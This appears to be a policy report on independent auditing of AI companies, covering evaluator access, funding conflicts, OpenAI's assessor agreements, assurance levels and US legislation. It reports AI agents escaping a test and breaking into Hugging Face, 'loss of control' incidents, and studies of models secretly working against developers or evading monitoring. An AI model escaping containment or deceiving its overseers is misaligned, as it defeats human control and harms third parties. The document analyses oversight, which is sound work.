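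The researchers first tested whether the software found the right passages. On their set of 360 questions, the top 15 passages included an average of 83.0% of the relevant material, compared with 80.5% for the best of the simpler search methods. On an existing test with a fixed set of contracts and privacy policies, the figure was 99.1%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the lower score on the first is consistent with the extra difficulty of having to find the right law and edition before finding the passage. Neither result measures how often the assistant's answers were correct. The AI provider's content filter also blocked four of the questions about public law.

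They then watched 24 people aged 18 to 24 use it to study two American measures: an enacted New York law on hiring software in public bodies and a proposed North Carolina law on chatbots that handle health information. Participants read each text alone for three minutes, explored it with the assistant for nine minutes, then answered questions aloud with the assistant hidden.

When the researchers asked participants what they would change, most wanted to know how the rules would work in practice. One asked what would happen to certain data after a 60-day retention period, and another saw nothing to ensure that employers followed the hiring law. The participants had barely heard of either measure, but their questions were reasonable and resemble those a regulator faces when a duty comes without a threshold or a way to check compliance.

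The study doesn't show that AI-Voyager improved anyone's understanding, because every participant used the assistant and there was no comparison group. Citations also made some participants more trusting without leading them to check the sources. One called the citations a way to cross-check the sources but admitted to not having checked any. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest putting the source text next to the assistant's answer and having users verify an important clause before they propose an amendment, but they haven't tested this. The study also didn't cover the tools for drafting and publishing amendments. Someone who finds a gap in a bill can post a correction on the site, but AI-Voyager has no formal channel to the legislature that could adopt it.

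## Access, independence and the power to act on findings

A complaint to the Commission can contain only what its author could find out. For example, someone with a ChatGPT account can show that the app endorsed a delusion on a particular day, but not that OpenAI knew about the problem before release, because any evidence of that is in the company's own files.

### What each kind of access can answer

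| Access | What the tester gets | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public account | The app as its users see it | Does the chatbot reinforce this delusion today? | How often does this happen across all users? |
| API | Scripted tests on named models | Which of ten models does it most often on the same prompts? | Does the app behave the same way? |
| Privileged access | Some unreleased versions, versions without safety filters, summaries of real use or internal documents | What could the model do if someone got past its safeguards? | Did the company leave anything out? |
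| A place inside the company | Some training data, logs, incident records and conversations with staff | Did the company run the tests it reported? | What happened in the areas it kept closed? |

An ordinary account is still the best way to find out how a chatbot behaves for the public, since a tester with deeper access inside the company may be examining a version that nobody else uses. Deeper access is also much harder to get. Anyone can open an account, but there are only a few dozen professional evaluation organisations in the world, as Andrew Freedman of the policy non-profit Fathom told NPR.

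Governments can restrict access too. According to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only in the autumn of 2026.

Even a tester inside the company may have too little time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two people from METR, a non-profit, and one from Redwood Research examine its internal records. Both organisations work on the risk of humans losing control of AI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three had two days on site at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose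 judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators had records the public could not get, but they still had to trust an AI reader, as a support group using Docent does.

### The evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that Transluce founded and chairs, set minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations in its first standard, AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025. AEF-1 comes with a checklist on test conditions and conflicts of interest, and it requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

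AEF-1, a voluntary standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it agreed to five days for its pre-release test of OpenAI's Astra model, reduced the scope of its work, and then got four. The standard didn't get SecureBio more time, but readers of the disclosure can see that a reassuring result from this test deserves less weight than one from a longer test.

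Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, thinks AI companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

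In September 2026 the companies seemed ready to give evaluators more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access similar to an employee's, and on 12 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Six days later the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than 200 signatures. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the signatories want companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want companies to admit several evaluation groups and give them all the same access as the company's own safety staff.

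Giving several groups access would make it harder for a company to pick the most lenient evaluator, and one group could catch another's mistakes. But these requests all concern what professionals need from companies, and none would give the public a say in what the evaluators look for.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

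All three dispute the company's reasons. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote, in posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he believed he was really fired for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

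OpenAI said its investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the three described in their open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said the researchers had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

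OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders have only the two accounts. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a company's rule on sensitive information while telling an investigator something useful. For future audits, the effect on other employees may matter more than who was right. Staff who saw colleagues lose their jobs after working with METR may be afraid to speak as openly to the next evaluator, even if those colleagues did break the rules. Written guidance on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce that fear.

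Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. The relationship continued, and in November OpenAI announced METR as one of four assessors.

### Who may publish and who may edit

OpenAI signed agreements with the four on 16 November 2026. It calls them the first phase of a longer programme and says they give assessors enough evidence to find failures the company hadn't anticipated. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

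| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and error) | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
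| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Zvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. The three dismissed employees say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the research teams.

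Editorial control had been in dispute since the September pledges. Amodei had argued that evaluators should publish their key findings without the company controlling the text, and OpenAI had also called for editorial independence. A columnist in Financial Express doubted that either company would let evaluators decide what the public learns. He accepted that instructions for exploiting a model should stay secret and that companies should be able to correct factual errors, but he wanted an independent reviewer with security expertise to decide what to withhold. The published report would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement.

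Apollo's agreement with OpenAI meets some of these conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. However, no independent reviewer checks OpenAI's requests.

The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week. If the logs show this, Apollo can report it. If Apollo can't get the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can't publish the claim. It can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm some information and explain how this limits its conclusions.

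Even so, these terms are better than those evaluators used to get. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as auditing. METR worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to influence whether the companies released the models.

### Who pays

An evaluator also has a reason to please a company that might hire it or give it access again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state assembly member, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, fears a repeat of the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

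Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic pays for their work directly. Accenture also has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, so a harsh report could put two of Accenture's sources of income at risk.

Transluce relies more on donations. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to accept money from AI developers, but not if the funder gets editorial control or can forbid an area of research. It must disclose any evaluation that a developer pays for, and had done no such evaluations as of the policy's last update on 3 November 2026. In 2025, it received no revenue from Anthropic or OpenAI themselves, but 32% came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings.

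So no AI company could have punished Transluce in 2025 by cancelling a contract. But 38% of its revenue came from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it tests, and Anthropic's staff gave more than five times as much as OpenAI's. If the donors own shares in their employers, a damaging report could leave them with less to give. Someone using Transluce's work to choose between Claude and ChatGPT should know about these donations, though they don't show that any finding was biased. The policy requires Transluce to disclose such funding when it publishes findings about a particular system.

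The percentages may understate these ties because the policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. A gift from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier and still owned shares would not count toward the 32%.

Transluce is not allowed to hold shares in AI developers. It also excludes people from an evaluation if they work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse.

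Such rules can't remove an evaluator's dependence on access. METR relies on donations, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. It has acknowledged that this encourages "a cordial relationship" with the companies. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their staff and that some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, founder of a British consultancy that assesses system safety, thinks some ties like these are unavoidable, because people with the necessary expertise will probably have worked together before.

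For METR at least, access may now be a greater constraint than money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

Several people want evaluators not to be paid directly by the company they are testing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. An evaluator could then criticise one company without losing that company's fee. But if the association also decided who received the money, evaluators would still have a reason not to upset the industry as a whole. Anthropic says it wants funding to come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

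### How much an audit can rule out

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a way to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before founding the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of AI companies. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss |
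|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually weeks; API access to several versions and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | At least months; some access to the models' internals, records and staff in several departments | Careless safety work, and favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
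| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, and also checks that the model being examined is the one the company has deployed. That last check would help when a model's behaviour changes but the product's name stays the same.

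Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Few groups of users could pay even $300,000.

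OpenAI's November agreements seem to fall between the first two levels. Access to training data and unreleased models goes beyond AAL-1, and Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. But an AAL-2 audit would also examine the company's practices more broadly and include interviews with its security, policy and product staff.

The levels could help lay readers, who would otherwise have to work out from the methods section what an audit might have missed. They could also mislead, because a level measures the depth of the audit, not the safety of the company. A developer could advertise an "AAL-3 audit" even if the auditor had concluded that its safeguards were very poor, and people who didn't read the conclusion might still be impressed.

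Many of the people behind the framework stand to benefit from more auditing. The paper's contributors include staff from Transluce, METR and Apollo, and two people from the AI Underwriting Company. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, the AI Underwriting Company also helps fund AVERI, as do employees of leading AI companies.

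### From findings to changes

After an audit at any level, somebody still has to make the company act on the findings. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools for this work, from software to written guides. They also interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build audit tools, at 24 organisations including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. They sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit.

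Many tools helped auditors evaluate systems or manage standards, but far fewer helped them discover harms, communicate results or campaign for changes. Only 45 of the 390 tools (about 12%) were for discovering harms, a category that includes incident databases and guides for communities. Auditors often adapted existing tools or built their own. They also struggled to get good data and to protect the integrity of their audits.

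The search ended in September 2023, so it misses newer tools such as Docent, and it found mostly English-language tools from Western organisations. The small number of campaigning tools doesn't prove a shortage, because a union that wants a company to change its software can use email, lawyers and meetings, none of which would appear in a catalogue of audit tools. Still, the auditors' accounts support the conclusion that better evaluation software would leave much of their work undone.

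A legal duty to test doesn't guarantee change either. Matt O'Shaughnessy, now at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only because the law requires it, which makes it harder to get support for deeper changes. In their guidelines, he and his colleagues recommend that audits also examine a company's internal incentives. For example, if a company pays its product teams to increase the time people spend with a chatbot, a test can measure the resulting flattery but won't remove the incentive. Bauer-Kahan fears that companies will test mainly to reassure the public, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both views could be right if the law required companies to fix serious faults as well as look for them.

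Brundage expects insurers to demand audits before they cover AI companies or firms that depend heavily on AI, and large customers might demand them too. Insurers care about losses they would have to pay for, so they may worry more about a cyberattack than about a chatbot that gradually isolates someone from their family.

Courts can act on a wider range of harms. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Unlike an evaluator, the attorney general can ask a judge to order the company to change.

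### American laws and proposals

California began to regulate evaluators in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. No law yet required companies to use evaluators. Anthropic supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them.

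A registry can identify auditors but cannot show what they have found. Newsom left two harder questions to a group of experts that was due to report in November: whether to require evaluators inside the companies with the most powerful systems, and whether to define what counts as an adequate audit.

Californians influenced these laws mainly through the legislators they elected. In a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey, about three-quarters of Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models, though this does not necessarily mean they want the public to do the testing.

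In the White House accord of 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen their own auditors or evaluators. The accord is one page long and voluntary, and Reuters notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. OpenAI nevertheless cites it as one reason for its November agreements, which suggests that a voluntary promise can have some effect when companies are already under pressure.

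The proposed FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, called for a committee vote in September. The bill relies on independent verification organisations, an idea Fathom put forward in June 2025. In Fathom's version, the government would license these organisations and authorise them to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Freedman argues that without government oversight, evaluators could depend on the large companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff".

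Licensing would give officials who answer to elected politicians some control over who may audit. However, Fathom helped to draft the bill, and OpenAI has told one of the bill's sponsors that it supports the licensing provision. This doesn't make licensing a bad idea, but it shows that professional evaluators and developers have had more chance to influence the rules than people who use the products. None of these measures yet has the force of the European Union's AI Act.

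Publication could also become an international duty. In October 2026, around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed that an international body keep a registry of serious security incidents involving advanced AI. They want it to become public eventually, which would let volunteers and journalists look for patterns that no single company had reported.

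### Professional evaluators and the public

Some of this work requires professional evaluators. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so publishing more documents can't replace an audit. Members of the public can't check claims about a confidential training run, however good their tools are.

But when evaluators get deeper access, other people can often check less of the result. When Transluce studied how chatbots respond to people in crisis, it published transcripts and rubrics that anyone could inspect and dispute. Letting the public inspect the evidence is the weakest of the three meanings of democratic oversight. In its six-week assessment at OpenAI, Transluce can examine unreleased models but can't publish results about those that stay inside the company, so the public has to trust Transluce.

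The public also had no role in choosing the questions. OpenAI and the assessors agreed on them, concentrating on whether models might escape control. That subject is important after the Hugging Face break-in, but the relatives of someone with delusions might have wanted something else examined. John Dewey's case for leaving inquiry to experts depended on the experts hearing what people needed. If a company responds to public concern by citing its assessors, but nobody has told them what the public is concerned about, professional evaluation has become a substitute for democratic oversight.

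Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, points out that academics, public agencies and civil society groups can also be evaluators. A regulator could also require embedded evaluators to spend some of their time on questions from the public. For instance, if an unusual number of people reported that a chatbot was reinforcing delusions, an evaluator inside the company could count how many real conversations resembled the reported ones and publish the total without revealing any conversation. None of the four assessments at OpenAI includes this task.
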